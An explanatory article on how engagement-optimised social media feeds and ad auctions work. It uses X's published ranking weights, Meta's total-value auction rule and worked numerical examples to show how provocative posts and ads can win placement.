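# Engagement optimisation in social media feeds and advertising, and its effects on content

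## What feeds and ad systems are built to maximise

Engagement optimisation means using machine-learned predictions to show each person the posts and ads they are most likely to react to. A reaction may be a click, a like, a reply, a purchase or a few more seconds of viewing. Most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly this way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven platforms. The same companies sell advertising space in the feed and use similar predictions to decide which ads each person sees.

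### One visit to a feed

When a user opens Instagram, servers at its parent company, Meta, gather candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Models estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post. The platform combines these estimates into a ranking score, usually a weighted sum, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which practitioners from large platforms helped to write, describes most commercial recommenders as variations on this design.

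When a user opens the app, an automated auction picks an ad to show between posts in the feed. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports Meta's own figure of billions of such auctions a day. To choose the winner, the platform weighs the advertiser's bid, how likely that user is to respond, and how good it judges the ad to be.

An *impression* is one showing of one post or ad to one person. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator, counts an ad impression as delivered when the ad appears on someone's screen, so an impression doesn't prove that anyone looked. *Engagement* is a person's recorded behaviour towards a post or ad, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It doesn't measure mood, so a furious reply still counts as engagement. The *click-through rate* is clicks divided by impressions,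 so an ad with 30 clicks from 2,000 impressions has a rate of 1.5 per cent. A *conversion* is a later action that the advertiser values, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Conversions often happen on the advertiser's own website, so Meta relies on data from sites and services it does not control.

For each impression, the platform records who saw what and what they did next, even if they did nothing. Engineers use these records to adjust the models until their estimates fit what people did, and later feeds run on the adjusted models. The records cover reactions only to posts the platform chose to show, so they provide no direct evidence of how people would have reacted to the posts it ranked too low to appear.

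An advertiser chooses a *campaign objective*, which is the result it asks the platform to produce, such as views, clicks, reactions or purchases. Meta's *Bidding* guide for developers describes the other main inputs, a budget and a bid strategy. The platform then chooses who sees the ad within the audience the advertiser allows, a step called *ad delivery*. If two shoe shops run the same ad with the same budget and both allow every adult in Leeds, but one asks for purchases and the other for video views, their ads will tend to reach different people.

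Feeds and ads both used to work more simply. Many platforms began with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, or with some other rule, and later switched to predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In advertising, people once set audiences and placements largely by hand. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) traces the change at Meta to 2021, when Apple cut off most of the device identifiers that had let Meta follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Meta gathered its automated tools under one brand in March 2022, launched automated shopping campaigns that August, and in January 2025 stopped advertisers from using detailed targeting to exclude people. In the automated campaigns, an advertiser now supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some creative material,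 and the system treats most audience details as suggestions. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta wanted to generate and target whole ads from a product image and a budget by the end of 2026. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a set of tools, announced in June 2026, that need only context and guidance from advertisers.

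### Why platforms optimise what people do

Feeds and ad systems are built in large part to make money. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Ad revenue is the number of ad impressions times the average price per impression. In the previous quarter, Meta (2026) reported 14 per cent more impressions than a year earlier and a 12 per cent higher average price, which together account almost exactly for the 27 per cent growth in its ad revenue. Longer visits leave room for more impressions, and Meta lists falls in engagement, "including time spent on our products", among the things that could hurt its ad revenue.

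Revenue doesn't depend only on how much time people spend on a platform. In the same filing, Meta warns that Reels, the short-video format on Instagram and Facebook, earns at a lower rate than the older feed and stories formats, but the company is investing in it anyway. What people do on the platform today matters to Meta partly because it affects whether they come back, which platforms call *retention*.

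Behavioural data is also easy to collect. Xinhua reported that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, and all of them produce this data without being asked anything. Clicks arrive within seconds. Ziv Epstein, first author on a study of X, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that platforms use engagement as their main gauge of interest because it is "easy to measure".

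Finding out whether people are glad they saw something takes much more work, because the platform has to interrupt them to ask, and it can do so for only a small fraction of impressions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts, and a platform can train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. But one platform put the typical correlation between such predictions and the real answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for only roughly 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Surveys do have the advantage that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users typically produces most of the likes and comments.

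People also find it hard to say what they want. A *stated preference* is what someone reports wanting when asked, as opposed to what their behaviour suggests. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people describing their ideal feed don't anticipate some choices that matter to them, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. In their experiment with 400 participants, an interview by a language model drew out enough of these choices that 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, while 29 per cent preferred the original. Giving a good stated preference therefore also takes the user much more effort than a click.

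"Maximise" needs some care here, because a company can aim at different things at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

- Company-wide goals, such as daily users or revenue.
- Team goals over six to twelve months, which staff measure against a group of users who did not get the new features.
- The figures that staff check in a test of one or two weeks before they launch a change.
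- The quantities inside the ranking formula itself, such as the estimated chance of a click.

An executive who is referring to the company's annual goals can truthfully deny that it maximises clicks, even if its ranking formula gives clicks a large weight. Besides predicted engagement, the formula often has hundreds of other terms and adjustments, and most platforms give substantial weight to some measure of quality.

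### Engagement as a proxy

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls engagement "only a crude proxy" for how much users benefit, since platforms rarely collect data on the benefit itself. People can engage with a post without benefiting from it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of someone who replies out of anger, clicks to find out what a post is about, or keeps watching because stopping is hard. The paper adds that some reactions are better evidence of value than others. A like suggests more strongly than a click that a person valued a post.

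Engagement can still be a useful proxy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a mathematical model to argue that if people only ever acted on reflection, maximising engagement would also maximise their benefit. The trouble arises when people act on impulse. The paper compares platforms with restaurants: a chef who makes salads as moreish as possible may still serve healthy salads, but the same effort spent on sweets produces unhealthy sweets. Restaurants know what is in their food, but a platform typically can't observe what its posts do for the people who read them, so it can't easily tell whether maximising engagement is good for them.

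A toy calculation shows the effect of relying heavily on a proxy for a post's value to readers. Let a post's score be *s* = *v* + *a*, where *v* is what the reader gets out of it and *a* is everything else that draws a reaction, such as annoyance or a misleading headline. If *v* and *a* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a post with score *s* has an average *v* of *s*/2. Posts with higher scores are still better on average, but only by half the difference in their scores.

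Now suppose that *a* harms the reader, so that her real benefit is *v* − *ca*, where *c* is the harm per unit of *a*. The average benefit of a post with score *s* becomes (1 − *c*)*s*/2. Choosing the top posts still helps her if *c* is below 1, but if *c* is above 1, higher-scoring posts do her more harm on average, and she loses more as the platform selects more strictly. The scoring and the engagement figures would be the same in both cases.

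The people who write posts also respond to what the platform rewards. If they learn to supply more *a*, so that it varies twice as widely as *v*, the share of a high score that reflects *v* drops from a half to a fifth. This pattern, in which a proxy becomes a worse guide once people act on it, is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Platforms have changed proxies because of this problem. In 2012 YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for better proxies among behaviours that might predict whether people keep returning. The best predictors were saving items and engaging deeply with varied content.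 Large amounts of shallow browsing were often a misleading signal once the analysis accounted for how much each person had seen. People also came back sooner after longer sessions, but that comparison is observational, and keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

These changes make the measure a better proxy for retention, but not necessarily for the user's benefit, since people also return to things they wish they used less.

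### Three claims about provocative content

Critics often say that engagement ranking "promotes outrage". This can mean that the system shows people more provocative content, that it leads people to make more of it, or that it changes the people who see it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about *exposure* is the easiest to test, since a researcher can compare two feeds. *Amplification* is how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in a stated comparison feed. If insults make up 6 per cent of the posts in someone's ranked feed and 4 per cent in her chronological one, the ranked feed amplifies insults by a factor of 1.5. A study described by Stanford University compared X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its "Following" feed, which draws on accounts that users have chosen. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one,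 because it shows more posts from whoever posts most often. Cunningham and colleagues also note that when platforms themselves test "chronological" feeds, they usually keep some quality filters and rules about variety. The difference between the two feeds therefore does not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

The claim about *production* concerns what publishers and creators make. Testing it means looking at how their output changes when the rewards change, because a feed can show more outrage just by choosing differently from the same pool of posts. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can hide the effect, because if every writer has already adapted, the same material fills the chronological feed too and the measured amplification shrinks. The platforms' long-running experiments with chronological feeds don't help much here, since they measured effects only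 on viewers, not on the people who post.

A person can see more hostile posts for months without changing their opinions. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom shift attitudes such as satisfaction or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. This finding doesn't contradict the claim that feeds expose people to more hostile posts. It also doesn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because an experiment that alters a few people's feeds leaves their friends, newspapers and politicians as they were.

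Researchers have studied this far more closely for posts than for ads, partly because ads have no chronological feed to serve as a baseline. Advertisers also pay for placement, so an inflammatory ad may reach many people because of a high predicted response or a large budget.

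## How a feed decides which posts to show

Outsiders know more about the "For You" feed on X than about any other system that gathers, scores and orders posts in this way. The company published part of the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and much more in 2026. Most of what outsiders know about other platforms comes from leaks and from papers by the platforms' engineers.

### Gathering candidates

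A large platform has millions of recent posts, too many for its best model to score on every visit, so a quicker process narrows them down first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how Twitter did this in 2023. It collected about 1,500 posts per visit, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model removed some of these, and a much larger neural network scored those that remained.

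In the 2026 system, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another, Phoenix, searches for posts from other accounts. Phoenix represents the user and each post as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, traces a single request in which the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a safety check after ranking removes some posts.

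Engagement already matters when a feed selects candidate videos, before it ranks them. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two teams at TikTok, describes a new way of finding these candidates. Older systems often represent a person's interests as one point in the space of embeddings, so someone who watches both cookery and motorcycle repair can be given a point between the two, near videos about neither. X-Rec generates several points, each time choosing a broad region and then a precise spot within it. The model learns by predicting which video a person will interact with next, and engineers can specify which reaction they want. A video that seems unlikely to get a reaction may therefore never reach the ranking stage. Two launches on one category of video raised engagement with that category by 4.1 per cent and engagement overall by 0.01 per cent.

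### Predicting each reaction

The ranking model estimates a separate probability for each reaction. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The August 2026 list is much longer and includes copying a post's link and blocking its author. JOPR counts about sixty predictions.

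Each prediction is about one person and one post. The current code is in *x algorithm*, a public repository from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now develops the feed. The model that makes the predictions is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and its input includes what the user has liked, replied to and shared.

The model scores each candidate post independently of the others. This lets X keep the scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes within that time may get a feed much like the last one.

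### Adding up the predictions

The platform then combines the probabilities in a weighted sum:

*score* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will react in a certain way, and each *w* is the number of points the platform gives that reaction. The company estimates the probabilities from data but chooses the weights itself. Li and Gao report that the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, one individual's reading of the code, lists a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested".

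Suppose a calm post and a hostile one compete for the same place in a feed. The probabilities in this table are made up, but the weights are Twitter's.

| Reaction | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Hostile post: probability | Hostile post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
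| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0005 | −0.037 | 0.002 | −0.148 |
| **Score** | | | **0.09** | | **0.29** |

The hostile post gets three times the calm post's score, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to object to it. This is because replies add 0.405 points to its score, far more than the 0.148 it loses to negative feedback. If a reply were worth 1 point, the calm post would score 0.028 and the hostile one −0.088. With the other weights unchanged, the hostile post ranks higher only when the reply weight is above about 5.6.

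The formula gives an angry reply as much weight as a grateful one. Li and Gao describe another property of the sum, which they call *engagement fungibility*. Because the formula adds its terms, a high prediction for one reaction can make up for a low prediction for another.

### Weights at Twitter, Facebook and X

Twitter gave some rarer events much larger weights. A reply that the post's author then engaged with added about 75 points to the post's score, and a report subtracted about 369, according to Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Platforms change such weights often. Twitter had already updated its file of weights once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* came out.

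The 2023 weights still matter for interpreting research because Milli and colleagues collected the feeds for their Twitter audit in February 2023. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* and think it highly likely that the algorithm with those weights, or a very similar one, produced them.

Facebook had adopted a similar points system in 2018, when it reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021 put a like at 1 point, an emoji reaction at 5 and a significant comment at 30, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Twitter gave replies a similar weight, at 27 likes each. The angry face was one of Facebook's emoji reactions, so it could add five times as many points to a post as a like. Facebook later lowered the value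 of the angry face and cut it to zero in September 2020, according to documents that the Washington Post described, but the formula still rewarded angry comments.

X published its current weights on 13 August 2026. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them.

| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
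| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | not counted | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, jointly with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute | see above | −58.8 |
| Block | see above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of real reports. Some readers instead divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so at those averages the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Part of a weight just makes up for a reaction's rarity, so the weight is a poor guide to how much the company values that reaction.

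With the August weights, and counting all the negative feedback as "not interested", the hostile post in the example still outscores the calm one, but only by 0.094 to 0.063. X has kept adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the user Mick on the code as of early December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. If a reply is still worth 5, the calm post now scores slightly higher, at 0.078 to 0.077. The "not interested" penalty has grown in points, as Mick says, but relative to a like it has shrunk since August, from 86 times the size to 79.

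Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's ranking on posts from the 2024 US election and found that applying X's new weights barely changed the order (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.995). In their reconstruction, replies supplied more than four-fifths of the average score under the old weights and remained the largest term under the new ones, so posts with high reply predictions did well either way. But their model put the average chance of a reply at roughly one in four, far above what anyone would expect in a real feed. When replies are rarer, the other terms matter more, so the new weights could change the order more.

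### Spacing and filtering

X adjusts the scores before ranking the posts. To stop one author from filling the feed, it multiplies the score of that author's *n*th post by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent, falling towards a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts she follows. Under the August weights, the hostile post would score 0.070 if it came from an account the user doesn't follow, which is still higher than the calm post's score. If it were the second post by an author she follows, it would score 0.059 and rank below the calm post.

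X also favours conversation between people who follow each other. When a mutual follower writes an original post, X raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20. The calm post would then score 0.138, higher than a hostile post from someone who isn't a mutual follower. But a hostile post from a mutual follower would score 0.544, because the higher weight multiplies the chance of a reply regardless of the reason for replying.

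A further step accepts slightly lower-scoring posts so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Filters also remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked, and posts containing words they have muted. A separate visibility system can put a post behind a warning or drop it. JOPR found that this system skips 26 of its checks when the user follows the author. For example, some spam detectors catch more spam but also raise more false alarms, and X applies them only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. An author's followers may therefore keep seeing a post that no longer reaches anyone else.

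The last step in building a feed is inserting the ads. The May 2026 version of xAI's *x algorithm* added a module that does this and tracks which posts are "brand-safe". X may then move ordinary posts so that an ad doesn't appear beside something the advertiser would object to.

### What X's code leaves out

Publishing code doesn't necessarily let outsiders work out what a feed will show. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the 2023 release as "highly redacted", though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the 2025 version of the code. They found 13 points where the public code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They could see that the feed attached notes about each post from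 Grok, xAI's language model, but not how Grok produced them. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps. According to Antipov, it included the weights, the filtering code, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the software X uses to train and run Phoenix. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the codebase had become roughly 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could even run the ranker. X also began letting some users download a summary of the labels that had limited the reach of their accounts or posts.

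X supplied synthetic data for experiments rather than its records of real users. Outsiders can therefore read that a reply is worth 5 points, but they can't work out from the code how likely X predicts a particular person is to reply to a particular post. These probabilities matter as much as the weights in the worked example. Researchers have to study feeds to find out whether hostile posts get high reply predictions.

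Some live settings are also missing from the published code. Mick traced a new penalty through the December code but could not find the last switch that would show whether it was on. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, describes Grok's role in choosing posts as unclear. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

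### Ranking by viewing time

Most people watch a video without liking it or commenting, so video platforms also predict how long they will watch. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok predicted viewing time as well as likes and comments. In 2016, YouTube's engineers described how they trained a model to estimate the expected watch time from showing someone a video. In training, a click counted for more the longer the person went on to watch.

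Suppose 10 per cent of people shown a video with a misleading title click on it and watch for 30 seconds on average, while 4 per cent of people shown a plainly titled video click on it and watch for 200 seconds. A system that maximises clicks ranks the misleading video higher, but one that maximises expected viewing time ranks it lower, because it averages 3 seconds of viewing per impression and the plainly titled video averages 8.

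Ranking by viewing time favours long videos. Two minutes spent on a dull ten-minute video count for more than a full viewing of an excellent 30-second one. Ranking by the share of the video that people watch favours short videos instead, so a platform has to combine the two measures or compare videos of similar length.

Viewing time also counts on X, where most posts are short. In August each predicted second added 0.004 points to a post's score. If the model's output is in plain seconds, five seconds add 0.02 points, as much as a 4 per cent chance of a like. A post predicted to keep the user reading 25 seconds longer than another would gain 0.1 points, more than the gap between the calm and hostile posts under the August weights. An argument in the replies could well hold someone for that long. Mick also found that the December formula included a prediction of whether people finish a video,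 but with a weight of zero.

### How today's reactions train tomorrow's predictions

In the model's training data, a reply to a post counts as 1 and scrolling past it counts as 0. A standard training rule penalises the model by −ln *p* when the user replies and by −ln(1 − *p*) when the user doesn't, where *p* is the predicted probability of a reply. If the model predicted a 3 per cent chance, the penalty is about 3.5 for a reply and about 0.03 for no reply. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which changes its predictions for similar people and similar posts.

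A person's recent reactions are part of the model's input, so they can change her feed by her next visit. Suppose she replies angrily to three posts about a parking dispute in her town. The model takes those replies into account and may predict that she is more likely to reply to similar posts. More of them then reach the top of her feed, even if her interest in parking has not changed, and she has more opportunities to reply. Her replies also become training data for predictions about her neighbours.

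If she loses patience and scrolls past these posts, the predictions fall again. The loop therefore corrects itself when the model overestimates her response to a post, because the platform shows her the post and records what she does. It corrects underestimates much less well, because the platform gets no reactions to posts it doesn't show.

X partly compensates by trying out unfamiliar posts, but this won't correct many underestimates, because only one such post is lifted in a feed and its place is still far down. In the August code, the system could lift a post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if it had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick reports that by December authors with up to 50,000 followers qualified, but only in the feeds of people who read the post's language.

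Hostile groups could also try to exploit the loop by mass-reporting a post. Antipov explains that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, and that the reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A crowd that arrives through a link in a group chat should therefore have little effect on the ranking.

Training changes the probabilities, and staff change the weights, usually after testing the new weights on some users. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people with the ranked feed spent more time on the platform than people with a chronological feed.

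### Signals besides engagement

X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. A platform can predict how users would answer such surveys and add those predictions to the ranking formula as another weighted term, though the predictions can be weak.

Other signals come from software that analyses the post itself. According to Mick, X stops showing a post in the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow its author once the post is labelled as insulting someone. X has also written a rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they draw unusually many reposts or link clicks for their number of likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". In early December the rule was switched off.

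In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X describes the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not find the final switch for this penalty, though he thinks it is probably on. Under the December weights, the label would lower the score of the hostile post in the example from 0.077 to −0.073. But the label is for posts that ask for replies, and a hostile post can provoke many without asking.

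## How an ad wins a place in the feed

Platforms score ads much as they score posts, by multiplying predicted reactions by weights. The platform sets the weights for posts, but for an ad the advertiser chooses the one reaction it wants, and the weight is the amount it will pay for that reaction.

### What the advertiser supplies

An advertiser on Meta sets an objective, an audience and a budget, and usually supplies several versions of the ad with different pictures or headlines. Meta's developer guide distinguishes the result that Meta should pursue from the billing event, which is what the advertiser pays for. A shoe shop can therefore ask for purchases but pay for impressions. It can also ignore reactions and bid to reach a predicted number of different people, with a limit on how often each person sees the ad. In most campaigns, Meta's software sets the individual bids.

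Meta decides the rest, including which version of the ad each person sees, when they see it and in which app. It also decides how many ads a feed contains. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li credited part of the quarter's growth in ad impressions to changes in how many ads Meta shows. She said sales through Meta's most automated campaign tools were over $75 billion a year, which is roughly a third of its ad revenue at that quarter's pace.

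If a shop uploads two versions of an ad, one with a sober headline and one with an alarming headline, Meta's system works out which gets more of the result the shop asked for and shows that one more often. The alarming headline can therefore reach most of the audience even if nobody at the shop or at Meta prefers it.

### The total value rule

The ad with the highest *total value* wins the auction, so the highest bidder can lose, as The Keyword notes. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide from a software vendor, writes the rule out:

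*total value* = *bid* × *estimated action rate* + *ad quality*

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one result, such as a click or a sale. The *estimated action rate* is the platform's estimate of how likely a given person is to take the action the advertiser wants. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of one impression to the advertiser. Ad quality is added to this value, so it must also be in dollars, and it works like a subsidy or a fine.

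Jon Loomer (2025), whose podcast covers Meta advertising, explains why Meta doesn't decide its ad auction on the bid alone. If it did, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate the feed, and users would suffer. Meta would often lose money too, because an advertiser who bids $2 a click pays nothing for an ad that nobody clicks.

The estimated action rate is specific to one person and one ad. According to Profitable Media, an advertising agency, it draws on the ads the person has engaged with before, including earlier ads from the same advertiser. The same ad can therefore have a much higher total value for one user than for another.

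### Two ads, two objectives

Suppose two shops advertise the same lamp with ads of equal quality. With the plain ad, 1 per cent of viewers click, and 5 per cent of those buy the lamp. With the provocative ad, 3 per cent click, but only 1 per cent of those buy it. The figures are invented, and the estimates are assumed to be accurate.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Plain ad | Provocative ad |
|---|---|---|
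| Clicks | 10 | 30 |
| Purchases | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value if both shops bid $0.50 a click | $5 | **$15** |
| Value if both shops bid $20 a purchase | **$10** | $6 |

The provocative ad wins easily if both shops ask for clicks, but the plain one wins if they both ask for purchases. The ads, the audience and people's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the campaign objective alone determines which ad appears in the feed.

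Advertisers with different objectives also compete for the same place. If the plain shop bids $20 a purchase and the provocative shop bids $0.50 a click, the provocative ad wins again, by $15 to $10. An advertiser bidding for sales can therefore lose impressions to one bidding for clicks.

A purchase objective doesn't always favour plain ads. The provocative ad would also win under a purchase objective if more than about 1.7 per cent of its clickers bought the lamp, because it attracts three times as many clickers. A purchase objective removes the reward for clicks that don't lead to a purchase. An objective of reactions or comments still rewards responses that don't lead to a purchase, including angry comments.

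### What the winner pays

Many ad auctions have used a second-price rule, under which the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. When both shops bid for clicks, the provocative ad has to beat a value of $5 per thousand impressions. Those impressions bring 30 clicks, so its owner pays about 17 cents a click, far below its 50-cent bid. When both bid for purchases, the plain ad has to beat $6 per thousand impressions, which bring half a purchase on average, so its owner pays $12 a purchase.

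The winner's price therefore depends on the runner-up and on the winning ad's estimated action rate. An ad that people are more likely to click needs a smaller payment per click to reach the same total value. In Loomer's description, automated bids have a similar effect because Meta tries to bid no more than it needs to win.

The billing event determines who bears the cost of a wrong prediction. Suppose the plain ad wins at $6 per thousand impressions, but people buy only half as often as the platform estimated. If the advertiser pays for impressions, each sale costs $24 instead of $12. If the advertiser pays for purchases, each sale still costs $12 and the platform earns half as much. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes this second arrangement for ads on other companies' websites and apps, where such advertisers pay only for the conversions Google delivers. On the July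 2026 call, Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's ad business as one where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". That fits payment per purchase much better than payment per impression, which Meta also offers.

### What the quality term penalises

According to Profitable Media, Meta has told advertisers that an ad's quality depends on how many people hide it, whether it uses clickbait or engagement bait, and what people experience after the click. LeadEnforce's *Crack the Code*, a guide from another vendor, also lists reports from users, sensationalist headlines, misleading images, appeals such as "Tag a friend to win", and signs of disappointment such as people leaving the advertiser's page at once. These are marketers' summaries, and they don't give the dollar cost of each fault.

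Because the rule adds quality to the score, a penalty changes the winner only if it is larger than the ad's lead. In the auction for clicks, the provocative ad leads by $10 per thousand impressions, so a $12 penalty would give the place to the plain ad. If both shops doubled their bids to $1 a click, the lead would grow to $20 and the same penalty would no longer change the result. A fixed penalty therefore restrains provocative ads less when bids are higher. However, Graphed presents the formula only as an approximation, and Meta may adjust the penalty to the size of the bids.

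With a smaller penalty, the provocative ad still wins, but its advertiser pays more. If the quality penalty is $3 per thousand impressions, the ad has to reach $8 instead of $5 to win, and under the second-price rule the advertiser pays about 27 cents a click instead of 17.

Most of the faults on these lists involve deception or begging for reactions. An ad can anger people with an accurate headline and link to a page that delivers what it offered. Unless enough people hide or report the ad, nothing on the lists would count against it, and its extra clicks would still raise its total value. X's label for posts that ask for replies has a similar gap.

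### Why clicks stand in for purchases

Purchases are much harder to predict than clicks, mainly because they are rare. To tell two ads apart with reasonable confidence, a platform has to show each of them about 4(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² times, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which people respond to the two ads. In the example, this comes to 400 impressions per ad for clicks and 80,000 for purchases.

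Many advertisers never buy that many impressions for one version of an ad. At $10 per thousand impressions, $50 a day buys the plain ad 5,000 impressions, which bring 50 clicks and two or three sales. Testing several versions makes the problem worse. If a shop shows 20 equally good versions of the plain ad 1,000 times each, then by luck about 12 will sell nothing and one or two will sell at least two lamps.

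Other difficulties come from what happens after the click. A person may click on Monday and buy on Friday, and until Friday their record looks the same as that of someone who will never buy. The platform may never learn of a sale on the advertiser's own website. A sale also depends on things outside the ad, such as the delivery charge or whether the product is in stock.

Small prediction errors can change which ad wins. If the platform estimates the plain ad's purchase rate at 0.03 per cent instead of 0.05, an error of two purchases in ten thousand impressions, the ad's value falls from $10 to $6 and it loses its lead. Engineers at Meta report that click and conversion predictions are so sensitive to numerical precision that rounding numbers more coarsely to speed up training can make the predictions worse.

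An advertiser with few sales may therefore ask the system to aim for clicks instead, to give it more results to learn from. This works well if everyone who clicks is about equally likely to buy, but badly for the two lamp ads, where the one with more clicks has fewer buyers. A compromise is to aim for people adding an item to the basket, which is more common than buying and closer to a sale than clicking.

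Clicks can influence the auction even when the advertiser asks for purchases. A platform can estimate the purchase rate as the chance of a click times the chance that a clicker buys. It soon has a good estimate of a new ad's click rate, but has to guess from similar ads how many clickers will buy. Suppose it assumes that 3 per cent of clickers buy for either ad. At $20 a purchase, the plain ad is worth $6 per thousand impressions and the provocative ad $18. The provocative ad wins until the platform has recorded enough sales, or enough clicks without sales, to correct the guess.

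### From tens of millions of ads to one

An ad must be shortlisted before it can compete in the auction. Meta has tens of millions of ads to choose from, and a system called Andromeda cuts them to a few thousand before larger models estimate how people will respond. Andromeda sorts the ads into a hierarchy of groups and subgroups and searches only the most promising branches. It uses more complex models for the segments worth most to Meta. Engineers at Meta reported that Andromeda found 6 per cent more of the ads it should find, and that ad quality rose by 8 per cent in selected segments.

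Meta built Andromeda partly because advertisers were uploading many more versions of their ads. Early in the rollout of Meta's generative tools, more than a million advertisers used them to make over 15 million ads in a month. By July 2026, 9 million small businesses were using at least one such tool. In October, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* that Andromeda could now consider a wider range of each business's products for each person.

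All of this has to happen while the feed loads. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that retrieving and ranking thousands of ads takes milliseconds. A system that Meta (2026) announced in March varies the amount of computing used for each request, choosing a simpler or more complex ranking model depending on what it has inferred about the person's situation and intentions.

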